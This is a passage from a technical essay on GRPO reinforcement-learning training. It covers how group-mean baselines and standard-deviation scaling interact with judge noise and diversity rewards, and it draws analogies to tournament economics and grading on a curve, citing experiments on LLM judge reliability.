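Here own(*y*) is the expected reward of answer *y*. The *externality*, ext(*y*), is the expected total reward of the other answers when *y* is in their group. Maximizing the group's average reward would require an α of +1, so that an answer is also credited for its effect on the others' rewards. A method whose baseline comes from outside the group has an α of 0, so this effect doesn't count. In GRPO and RLOO α is negative, because an answer that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward.

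Each answer is therefore judged by its own reward minus the average reward of the others. These differences add up to zero for any policy, so the game is a zero-sum tournament. With ordinary rubric scores, the externality is the same constant for every answer, so α has no effect and the formula reduces to the result for centered scores.

Subtracting the group mean weakens a diversity bonus, and in groups of two it removes the bonus entirely. Both answers get the same bonus for differing from each other, so two different good answers end up with an advantage of zero, just as two copies of one good answer do. In larger groups, GRPO keeps a fraction (*G*−2)/(2(*G*−1)) of the bonus's proper weight. This fraction is a third with four answers and three sevenths with eight, and it stays below one half however large the group is.

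The paper's remedy, Team-GRPO, rewards each answer in proportion to the change it makes to the group's average reward. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was trained to answer survey questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country would, so that its answers matched the distribution of opinion there. The reward penalized an answer for repeating others in its group. The table gives the squared distance from the real distribution on new questions, which was 0.197 for the untrained model.

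| Answers per group | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

With two answers per group, GRPO left the model much worse than before training. On 97 percent of the test items, at least nine in ten of its answers were identical, usually because it had converged on the majority opinion. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference, with a distance of 0.508. Plain REINFORCE (α = 0) reached a distance of 0.131, between those of GRPO and Team-GRPO, as the formula predicts.

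A second test used open-ended prompts and a reward that multiplied quality by distance from the other answers, to preserve diversity. With groups of two, the number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.33 to 2.65 under GRPO and rose to 4.56 under Team-GRPO. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten attempts. Its individual answers were better than Team-GRPO's, however, scoring 9.04 against 8.51 on the first attempt.

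Win rates are the group-dependent reward that most resembles a curve. Suppose a judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Four answers with a clear order get rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, whether all four are good or all four are bad. Each comparison awards exactly one point, so the rewards in a group of *G* answers always sum to *G*/2. The average reward is therefore 1/2 under any policy, and its gradient is zero.

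The GRPO update isn't zero, because it favors answers that are likely to beat what the policy currently writes. The paper describes win rates as harmless when they are the only reward. An answer that wins takes its points from the others, so its externality is a constant minus its own reward. The update then moves in the direction that raises the answer's own chance of winning, scaled up by *G*/(*G*−1). The scaling matters if a developer adds the win rate to an absolute rubric score. Relative to the rubric, GRPO gives the win rate twice the intended weight in groups of two and about 1.14 times the intended weight in groups of eight.

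### Contests between people

Economists have studied relative rewards since Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* in 1981. In their basic model two workers compete for a large prize, *W*<sub>1</sub>, and the loser gets a smaller one, *W*<sub>2</sub>. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and effort has a cost, *c*(*e*), that rises with the amount of effort *e*. A worker gains from a little more effort only to the extent that it raises the chance of winning. If the workers are equally able and choose the same effort, each of them stops where

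$$(W_1-W_2)\,f(0)=c'(e)$$

The right-hand side is the cost of one more unit of effort. The *f* on the left is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck, so *f*(0) measures how often the contest is close enough for a little effort to decide it.

Noise weakens this incentive. Suppose two equally able pupils compete for one A, and luck shifts each mark by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. One more point of real performance then raises a pupil's chance of the A by about 5.6 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the gain is only about 2.8, and the teacher would have to double the value of the A to restore the incentive. Unequal ability also weakens the incentive. If the standard deviation is 5 points but one pupil is 10 points ahead, an extra point raises either pupil's chance by only about 2.1 percentage points.

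Lazear and Rosen also showed that a contest can serve an absolute goal. If workers are indifferent to risk, an employer who sets the gap between prizes correctly gets the same effort as one who pays for each unit of output. To set that gap, the employer has to know how noisy output is. Centered GRPO needs no such adjustment. Random error in the judge's scores makes individual steps more erratic but leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the error averages zero for every answer. Standardization makes the average update depend on noise again, because noise inflates the standard deviation and so shrinks the part of each advantage that reflects real differences.

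Classroom evidence only modestly supports the idea that curves make students work harder. In *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?*, Czibor, Onderstal and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment at a Dutch university that compared a curve with a fixed standard. They found no significant effect on students' preparation or exam performance. They suggested that these students placed little value on high marks, which in Lazear and Rosen's terms means that the gap between the prizes was too small.

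Relative rewards can also reduce effort. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) studied fruit pickers on a British farm that at first paid a lower rate per kilo when average output in the field was higher, so each picker's hard work cut everyone else's pay. Average productivity was at least 50 percent higher under a fixed rate per kilo. Under the relative scheme, the pickers held back, especially when they worked beside friends. In the tournament formula, their weight α on colleagues' pay was positive, whereas GRPO's α is negative.

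*Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, describes an office-work experiment in which participants assessed each other's output. Those competing for a prize marked their rivals down, and many worked less because they expected their rivals to do the same. The tournament raised effort only when participants could not sabotage each other.

### A class with only one learner

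These effects depend on people anticipating a contest and responding to it, which the answers in a GRPO group don't do. The policy writes each answer separately, so one cannot spoil another, and doing so would gain nothing when the judge scores each answer alone. Group-dependent rewards are a partial exception. The negative α gives credit to an answer that lowers the other answers' rewards, which the paper compares to spite in small animal populations. Training makes such answers more common even though nothing in the group intends the harm.

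Grading on a curve can also reduce pupils' effort. A pupil who always comes last may stop studying, and one who is far ahead may coast. GRPO has no counterpart to this because an answer makes no effort. A low advantage makes the answer less probable, which is the purpose of the training step. Learning stalls when every answer in a group fails, but this is because their scores are all the same, and it resumes as soon as one answer does better.

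All the answers in a group also come from a single learner. On a curve, one pupil's gain is another's loss. In GRPO, high and low advantages update the same parameters, so the policy learns from its worst answer as well as its best. The closest human equivalent is a writer who drafts eight versions of a paragraph and studies what separates the good drafts from the bad ones. In this respect GRPO resembles ipsative scoring more than a curve, although it compares each answer with the learner's current performance rather than its past performance.

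GRPO draws a new comparison group from the current policy at every step, whereas a publisher of standardized tests keeps the norm group fixed, so a pupil who improves can climb from the 50th percentile to the 90th. Early in GRPO training, when answers to the bicarbonate question average 0.6, an answer that omits only the optional interpretation scores 0.94 and becomes more probable. Once the policy averages 0.97, the same answer still scores 0.94 under the same rubric, but it becomes less probable because its score is now below the mean.

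## Signal and judge noise when a group's scores are nearly equal

When an answer scores slightly below its group's mean, it may be slightly worse than the others, or the judge may have made a small mistake.

### Reliability within a group

Testing specialists separate these two possibilities by treating each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, *q<sub>i</sub>*, and a random error, *e<sub>i</sub>*:

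$$r_i=q_i+e_i,\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The *quality spread*, σ<sub>q</sub>, is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers in one group. *Judge noise*, σ<sub>e</sub>, is the standard deviation of the part of the judge's error that changes when it scores the same answer again. If this error doesn't depend on quality, the score variance is the sum of the two variances, and *reliability* is the share of it that comes from quality. This model leaves out errors that repeat, such as a steady preference for longer answers.

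Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, a teaching module for educators, describe reliability as the relative consistency of scores. The word "relative" matters because the same amount of error distorts a comparison more when the things compared are more alike. Suppose a judge has noise of 0.05 on two prompts, A and B. Answers to prompt A have a quality spread of 0.15, while answers to prompt B are nearly equal, with a spread of 0.02.

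| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality spread | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Judge noise | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.158 | 0.054 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Chance that the higher-scoring of two answers is better | 90% | 62% |
| Typical advantage from quality, with standardization | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Typical advantage from noise, with standardization | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Typical advantage from quality, with centering only | 0.15 | 0.02 |
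| Typical advantage from noise, with centering only | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chances of 90 and 62 percent hold if quality and noise are both normally distributed. On prompt B, the judge orders a pair of answers correctly only slightly more often than chance, although the errors in its scores are no larger than on prompt A.

Standardization gives both prompts the same total weight, because the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of answers. On prompt B, 86 percent of that weight is noise. Without dividing by the standard deviation, prompt B's squared weight would be about 12 percent of prompt A's (0.0029/0.025).

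If an answer scores 0.05 above its group's mean, the best linear estimate of its true lead is 0.05 times the reliability, or 0.045 on prompt A and 0.007 on prompt B. Standardization gives the answer an advantage of +0.32 on prompt A and +0.93 on prompt B, so the lead counts almost three times as much on prompt B, even though the estimated true lead is smaller there.

Multiplying a group's centered scores by any number scales signal and noise equally, so leaving out the division doesn't make prompt B's scores more accurate. The noise on prompt B is two and a half times as large as the signal either way. Rescaling changes only how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts.

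How much this matters depends on the rest of the batch. If half the prompts are like A and half like B, quality accounts for 52 percent of the total squared advantage with standardization and 82 percent with centering alone. If every prompt is like B, it accounts for 14 percent under both methods. Centering reduces the influence of noise by giving more weight to prompts with more reliable scores, but there may be few of those left near the ceiling. Averaging repeated scores improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but the judge would have to score each answer to prompt B about 56 times to make its scores as reliable as prompt A's.

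### False deductions in a group of perfect answers

Rubric scores can contain noise of this size even when the judge rarely makes a mistake. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and all eight answers in a group satisfy every criterion, the judge makes 80 checks. If each check has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly marking a criterion as failed, the chance that the judge gets all 80 right is 0.98<sup>80</sup>, or about 20 percent, so about 80 percent of such groups contain at least one false deduction.

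The standard deviation of a perfect answer's score is then about 0.044, close to the 0.05 assumed for prompts A and B. The answers do not differ in quality, so reliability is zero. GRPO still produces a full-sized update whenever the scores differ. In about 36 percent of groups, exactly one answer falls below full marks, and that answer gets the maximum penalty of −2.65.

In this case, DAPO's rule of discarding groups with equal scores removes the 20 percent of groups that the judge marked correctly and keeps the 80 percent in which the judge made a mistake.

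The noise also hides real flaws. Suppose seven answers are perfect and the eighth misses one criterion. There is a 76 percent chance that the judge wrongly takes at least a tenth of a point off one of the seven, and the flawed answer may then tie with a perfect one or score above it.

False penalties cancel out over many steps if the judge is equally likely to err on any answer, but if it errs more often on one style of answer, the penalties add up and training removes that style.

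### The same problem in a uniform class

Testing specialists met this difficulty when they began to write tests that most pupils were supposed to pass. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that variability is irrelevant to a criterion-referenced test, but reliability coefficients depend on it. If all 25 pupils know all 20 words and two of them make a careless slip, the reliability of the scores is zero, even though the test correctly shows that the pupils know the words. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, a commentary on six papers that summarize ten years of work in the field, credits Popham and Husek with pointing out that much of traditional psychometric theory worked poorly for such tests. Among other questions, the six papers address how else to measure the tests' reliability.

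Glaser had a similar situation in mind when he proposed criterion-referenced measurement. According to *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, he saw that when teaching works so well that nearly every pupil approaches a perfect score, comparing their scores with one another makes no sense.

A good judge can therefore have low reliability within a group. A judge with a noise of 0.05 can tell an answer worth 0.95 from one worth 0.60 almost every time, but it can't reliably order answers that differ by 0.02. Because reliability also depends on how much the answers vary in quality, a figure from one set of answers doesn't carry over to a set with a different spread. If a developer tests this judge on answers from weak and strong models together, with a quality spread of 0.30, its reliability is 0.97, whereas on prompt B it is 0.14 with the same noise.

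Grading on a curve has the same problem. Kulick and Wright (2008), in *The Impact of Grading on the Curve*, ran Monte Carlo simulations of many random classes and exam results to test whether curved grades give the highest marks to the students who prepared best. They concluded that such grades may be unfair because chance affects the results of any one exam. In their model, a curve works much better in a class of mixed ability than in one whose students are all strong.

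The reliability model can be applied to a large class where the top fifth of scores get As and both preparation and luck are normally distributed. If preparation has a standard deviation of 15 points and luck has a standard deviation of 5, about 82 percent of the As go to students in the best-prepared fifth. If the standard deviation of preparation is only 2 points, the figure falls to about 37 percent, compared with 20 percent if As were assigned at random.

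Bailey and Steed (2012), in *The Impact of Grading on a Curve*, checked Kulick and Wright's prediction against marks from real university courses. Among first-year students of mixed ability, scores on six assessments in a semester were moderately strongly correlated, so chance did not dominate them. This supports the prediction for mixed-ability classes. They had no comparable data on a uniformly strong class, the case that resembles a group scoring near the ceiling, and they encouraged others to study it.

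### Training on noisy scores with and without the division

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of dividing by the standard deviation when scores are noisy and finely graded. The paper mainly presents DARLING, a method that multiplies an answer's quality score by a measure of how much the answer differs from the rest of its group. The researchers left out this division on the grounds that it amplifies noise, and they ran a separate comparison to check that choice.

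Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight answers to each. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers on a continuous scale. GPT-4o then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of ArenaHard 2.0, which both measure how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent. The table shows the win rates, adjusted for length and, on ArenaHard, also for formatting. The researchers repeated the comparison with two diversity measures, one that counts word sequences found in no other answer and one that sorts answers by meaning.

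| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | ArenaHard, with division | ArenaHard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × distinct word sequences | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × distinct meanings (DARLING) | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Omitting the division improved five of the six results, by 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points. The sixth, on ArenaHard, fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. On mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference.

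This pattern fits the reliability model, but it is only indirect evidence that noise is responsible. Li and colleagues trained one model per condition and do not report a measurement of the reward model's noise. Omitting the division also changes the size of every update, so a better step size could explain some of the gain. The scores also were not crowded near a maximum, since this kind of reward model has no maximum score.

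Li and colleagues also write that standardization helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and close together. Suppose the judge's noise on prompt B were 0.002 instead of 0.05. Reliability would be 0.99, so the small differences between the answers would be real. Centering alone would still give prompt B less than 2 percent of prompt A's squared weight, and the policy would hardly learn from it. Standardization would give the two prompts equal weight. This may be why standardization helped in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, where the rewards came from checking answers to math problems.

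Even when the scores are trustworthy, a developer may not want a true improvement of 0.02 on one prompt to count as much as one of 0.15 on another. If the rubric's scale reflects how much the differences matter, centering alone weights them correctly. The case for enlarging a difference of 0.02 is stronger if the scale is compressed at the top, so that 0.02 separates a good answer from an excellent one.

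### One vote out of forty

Dividing by the standard deviation can also enlarge real but minor differences. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit. Several people had replied to each request, suggesting different titles. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people at random and rewards the model's list only for titles that this person named. For films, the choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. The other 15 percent or so came from everything else, including the quality of the list, so the advantages were roughly as noisy as those for prompt B.

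One remedy is to average the reward over everyone who replied, so that a title suggested by one person in 40 earns 1/40 and a title suggested by all 40 earns 1. But Rank-GRPO compares eight lists at each position and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If one list earns 1/40 at some position and the other seven earn 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested its title. The team proves that this scaling can amplify one person's vote by a factor as large as the number of people. With rewards of only 0 and 1, the scale factor for groups of eight varies by a factor of no more than 1.51.

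In one run that averaged rewards and divided by each group's standard deviation, Llama-3.2-3B diverged. After about 850 steps, its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But the run also lacked control on list length. With length control, the averaged reward trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model without trouble, and the division even improved the results. The team calls the amplification a worst case rather than a typical outcome. The divergence is best read as a warning about combining the division with other weaknesses.

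The team preferred to improve the scores. They reward a title if anyone who replied had named it, which keeps the rewards at 0 or 1 and removes the random choice of person. For films, the share of comparisons in which all eight lists earned the same reward fell from 55 to 12 percent. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method reached Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score in 25 to 53 percent of the steps. Both methods divide by the group's standard deviation, so the gain came from scores that contained more information about the lists. The advantage was mostly speed, since the final results were often close when the team trained with both methods until neither improved.

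### Filtering prompts by reward variance

If low-variance prompts contribute mostly noise, a developer can drop them. Wang, Gui and colleagues studied this in *RAGEN-2* (2026) with language-model agents, which take a series of actions in an environment such as a puzzle or an online shop. They noticed that the agents' reasoning often became generic during training, still varying between attempts but no longer depending on the problem. They call this *template collapse* and attribute it to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards.

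Their argument starts from a bound on the part of the update that comes from rewards. Write *g* for that part, *A<sub>i</sub>* for the advantage of attempt *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* for the gradient of its log-probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert g\rVert=\Big\lVert\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i s_i\Big\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert s_i\rVert^2}$$

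With centered advantages, the first factor on the right is the standard deviation of the rewards, so *g* must shrink as the rewards converge. The update also contains a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a bonus for varied output, neither of which depends on the rewards. On a prompt with almost no reward variance, these two terms dominate the update, and they push the reasoning in the same generic direction for every prompt.

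Standardization makes the first factor equal to 1 whatever the variance, as long as the rewards are not all identical, so the bound no longer forces *g* to shrink. A GRPO update on a low-variance prompt can stay large, and the risk is that it reflects noise in the rewards.

To test the mechanism, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The reward gradient grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the bonus stayed flat. Their two descriptions of the lowest-variance group are hard to reconcile. In the main text they write that reward gradients nearly vanish there, but in the plot's caption they write that substantial gradients persist and carry almost no useful signal. The first description fits the bound for centered advantages, and the second fits what standardization would do to noise.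 Either would be a reason to skip such prompts, but they imply different causes of harm, and the experiment doesn't show which one occurred.

A more direct experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The team sorted the prompts at each step into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agent trained on the highest quarter solved 21.1 percent of the puzzles, and the next solved 19.5 percent. The agents trained on the two lowest quarters, where the variance was close to zero, solved 10.7 and 11.0 percent.

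Their practical method ranks the prompts in each batch by variance and keeps the highest until they make up a set share of the total variance, usually 90 percent. The table shows how filtering changed the peak success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, in percentage points. FrozenLake is a navigation game on slippery ice, MetaMathQA is a set of math questions, and Countdown is a number puzzle. PPO, the only method in the table that uses a value model, was the team's main setting.

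| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
| DAPO | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

Wang and colleagues give GRPO's average gain as 3.7 points, but their figures for the four tasks average 2.35. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gained least from filtering. One would expect this if filtering and omitting the division have similar effects, since both reduce the weight of low-variance prompts. However, the differences are small, and peak success rates from individual runs are a noisy basis for comparing methods.

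In the reliability model, the variance of the scores includes noise, so a variance filter can keep a prompt whose scores are unreliable. A third prompt with the same quality spread as B, 0.02, but a judge noise of 0.15 would have a score variance of 0.0229. The filter would keep it because that variance is almost as high as prompt A's, even though its reliability is below 0.02. Wang and colleagues saw this limit when they made the ice in FrozenLake more slippery. Filtering clearly helped while up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared when 80 to 100 percent was random.

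Filtering prompts by score variance also fails when all prompts have similar variance. In one FrozenLake experiment with GRPO, the standard deviation of the variances was a third of their mean, and filtering lowered the success rate by 5.0 points. In two Sokoban experiments, that ratio was above 1 and filtering helped. With eight normally distributed scores, sampling error typically puts the measured variance off by about half its true value, so a filter choosing among prompts with similar variance is choosing partly at random.

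The team also tried filtering within prompts, keeping every prompt but only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. This raised Sokoban success from 12.9 to 16.8 percent. In the same comparison, filtering whole prompts reached 23.6 percent. They explain that when a prompt has little natural variance, selecting its extremes amplifies noise. On prompt B, an answer usually gets an extreme score because the judge made an unusually large error.

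As the agents improved, more prompts had zero variance in their scores, so the filter kept fewer prompts. When a policy scores near the maximum on its whole training set, filtering saves computation but eventually leaves little to train on.

### Weighting groups by how noisy they are

A gentler alternative is to keep every group but reduce the weight of the unreliable ones. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, developed a method of this kind, S-GRPO, for mathematics problems. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or reason well and slip at the end, so they treat the reward of 0 or 1 as a noisy sign of good reasoning. They assume that each reward has the same probability *p* of being wrong. If a fraction *r̄* of a group's answers earn the reward, the estimated true fraction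 is

$$t=\frac{\bar r-p}{1-2p}$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearest end. They then multiply GRPO's standardized advantages by the weight that minimizes the expected squared error against the true advantages:

$$w=(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

This omits a small constant in the denominators. The weight is the correlation between observed and true rewards, which is the square root of the reliability. For prompts A and B, this rule would give weights of 0.95 and 0.37. Prompt B's squared weight would be about 15 percent of prompt A's, close to the 12 percent from centering alone. Dropping the division is therefore a rough form of noise-aware weighting, and it works here because the judge is equally noisy on both prompts.

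The weight is highest when a group is evenly split and falls as the group becomes lopsided. With *p* at 0.10, a group of eight with four right answers gets a weight of 0.80. With seven right answers, the weight is 0.42, which reduces the low answer's advantage from −2.65 to −1.11. If *p* is 0.15, the weight for that second group is zero, because the assumed errors alone could explain the one low score. S-GRPO would therefore give no weight to such groups, which become common near the ceiling. This prevents a false deduction from affecting the policy, but it discards every real near miss.

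Shen and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the rewards at random and found that GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO did. This test gives S-GRPO an advantage, because the added errors follow the pattern its formula assumes. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct without added noise, using identical settings for each method. S-GRPO averaged 49.7 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3 for Dr. GRPO and 46.3 for GRPO. S-GRPO led Dr. GRPO by a similar margin on a 7-billion-parameter model, but that comparison is less reliable because the Dr. GRPO figure comes from its original paper.

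Applying this to rubrics would require estimating the judge's error rate, and one value of *p* wouldn't fit every criterion. For example, "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" is easier to check than "explains why the first correction is only partial". Setting *p* too low leaves in noise, while setting it too high removes signal.

### Larger advantages without new information

Some researchers instead try to restore nonzero advantages in groups whose scores are all equal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes adding "virtual samples" to these groups. Virtual samples are invented reward values that don't correspond to any answer. The training code includes them when it computes the mean and standard deviation, so the real answers get nonzero advantages. The number of virtual samples never exceeds the number of real ones, which limits the bias they introduce.

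Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested a simple version of this idea. They selected about 4,300 math problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight of its attempts, and trained only on those. In the version they call zero-padding, they added *k* invented rewards of 0 to each group. With eight right answers and sample standard deviations, each right answer then gets an advantage of

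$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{k(7+k)}{8(8+k)}}$$

The padding gives all eight answers the same advantage, which is 0.33 with one added zero, 0.58 with three and 0.97 with eight. Raising every answer's advantage equally is like changing the baseline, and when the policy is almost always right, it adds almost nothing to the average direction of training. In a single step, it mainly raises the probability of the answers the policy happened to write relative to equally good ones it didn't.

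The table gives the average score of Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 38.74 |
| Zero-padding, *k* = 1 | 36.60 |
| Zero-padding, *k* = 2 | 32.90 |
| Zero-padding, *k* = 3 | 35.87 |
| Zero-padding, *k* = 8 | 32.36 |
| Zero-padding, random *k* | 34.51 |

Every version did worse than GRPO, and three did worse than no training at all. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, scoring 30.70 with three added zeros against 28.93 for GRPO. Yang and colleagues conclude that an advantage can be large without being informative. Their experiment doesn't directly test the method in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which adjusts the number and values of its virtual samples to the group.

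They also tried putting real wrong answers into the groups. The most successful method prompted the policy to write incorrect solutions and used two of these in each group of eight. This raised the average to 41.22 for the larger model and 31.53 for the smaller one. When they instead changed only the final answer of a correct solution, the larger model scored 33.38. Both methods restored reward variance, but the second penalized sound reasoning, much as a judge's false deduction does.

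The wrong solutions helped because the policy could learn from how they differed from the right ones. The same approach would be harder to use when nearly every answer meets the rubric's criteria. A deliberately flawed answer to the bicarbonate question could teach the policy to avoid errors it seldom makes, but it would not show which of two excellent answers is better.

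## How LLM judges err on answers of similar quality

The reliability of 0.14 for prompt B depends on an assumed judge noise of 0.05. Researchers have measured actual judge noise by having judges score the same answers repeatedly, and the results vary with the judge and the question it has to answer.

### How much a single score varies

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 questions from ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics, with two good answers to each. Two judges rated every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran at the default *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, both near the scale's ceiling.

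Repeated ratings of the same answer by the same judge had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, or 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. This random variation made up 44.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and differences between questions made up the other 55.3 percent. Those differences don't help GRPO, because it compares answers to the same question. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the errors are normally distributed, one rating of each answer would put the better one ahead only about 59 to 66 percent of the time, much as on prompt B.

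The judges also compared the two answers directly, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the majority, and on 28 percent of the questions, more than a fifth of the verdicts did. Both judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are small models from 2024 and 2025, so these figures may overstate the noise in current judges.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a much more consistent judge. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 30 answers to questions about software repositories against yes/no criteria in five separate runs. All five runs agreed on all but about four of the 510 criterion judgments (99.2 percent agreement).

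If every check had the same chance of a random error, that chance would be about 0.16 percent. The example of eight perfect answers on a ten-item rubric assumed 2 percent, which produced at least one false deduction in 80 percent of groups. At 0.16 percent, this would happen in only 12 percent of groups. But the errors are probably not spread evenly. A borderline criterion applies to all eight answers in its group, so scores may be very noisy for a few prompts and have almost no noise for most.

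An LLM judge can give the same verdict on every run and still be wrong. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Opus 4.5 had an average kappa of 0.983 with its own repeated verdicts but 0.88 with human graders on a separate set of 200 judgments. At least some of its disagreements with people therefore seem to be repeated errors.

### Why narrow criteria vary less

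A judge that gives one broad rating has to decide how much accuracy, clarity and completeness each count, and where an 8 ends and a 9 begins, and it can decide differently each time. A narrow criterion settles most of these questions in advance. The grading prompt for the refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas* tells the judge to check a single criterion, ignore its own opinion of the work, and answer no if any part of the criterion is unmet. Experts had already removed criteria that at least two of three reviewers found invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

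Adding up many small verdicts also reduces noise, because independent errors partly cancel. With ten equally weighted criteria and an error rate of *ε* per check, the noise in the total score is

$$\sigma_e=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{10}}$$

which is 0.044 when *ε* is 2 percent and 0.013 when it is 0.16 percent. The errors may not be independent if the judge marks every criterion in one call, since its general impression of an answer can affect all the verdicts. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of twelve essay-scoring models, found that scoring each dimension in a separate call roughly halved a measure of halo.

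Some of the steadiness of yes/no criteria is simply coarseness. Two answers that both pass get the same mark every time, however much they differ. *Item response theory*, a family of models from educational testing, describes this precisely. In the version that Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied to judges, the probability that an answer of quality θ scores at least *k* is

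$$P(Y\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

Here β<sub>k</sub> is the threshold for score *k*, and α measures how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of it. A yes/no criterion has one threshold, and the information it provides about quality is α²*P*(1−*P*), where *P* is the chance of passing. A criterion that an answer passes 98 percent of the time provides about a thirteenth of the information of an equally sharp criterion that it passes half the time. A criterion that answers almost always pass can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still provide very little information about which answer is better.

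Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 models, with several versions of each grading prompt that differed only in typos, line breaks or synonyms. No judge was acceptably consistent on every criterion. A yes/no question on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable had a reliability of 0.34 to 0.53, well below the conventional minimum of 0.7. If nearly every reply was understandable, the question would have had little variation to measure. Another yes/no question, on whether the reply was grounded, reached 0.70 to 0.73. For three other criteria, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to at least 0.90. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

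### Repeat scores from 2026 judges

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each of these six judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, scoring every answer three times. Repeated grades were identical 73 percent of the time. Their standard deviation was 0.050 of full marks, the value assumed for prompt B, and ranged from 0.080 for Luna at low effort to 0.026 for Sonnet 5 at high effort.

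The judges also graded official answers, which deserve full marks, for 16 of the questions. They gave the official answer at least 0.9 in 285 of 288 gradings and zero in the other three. In each of those three cases, the same judge gave the same answer full marks both other times it graded it. At this error rate, about 8 percent of groups of eight perfect answers would include an error, and GRPO would give the misgraded answer an advantage of −2.65. Taking the median of three scores would have removed all three errors.

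Six of the questions had no published rubric, and most of these were essay tasks. The models' average scores on these six were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. Reliability between judges was 0.47 on the six and at least 0.94 on the rest. Yet the judges disagreed about a typical answer no more than they did on most other questions. Lin concludes that reliability was low because the answers' scores differed so little, while the noise in the judging was ordinary, as on prompt B. Without human graders, Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to detect differences between them.

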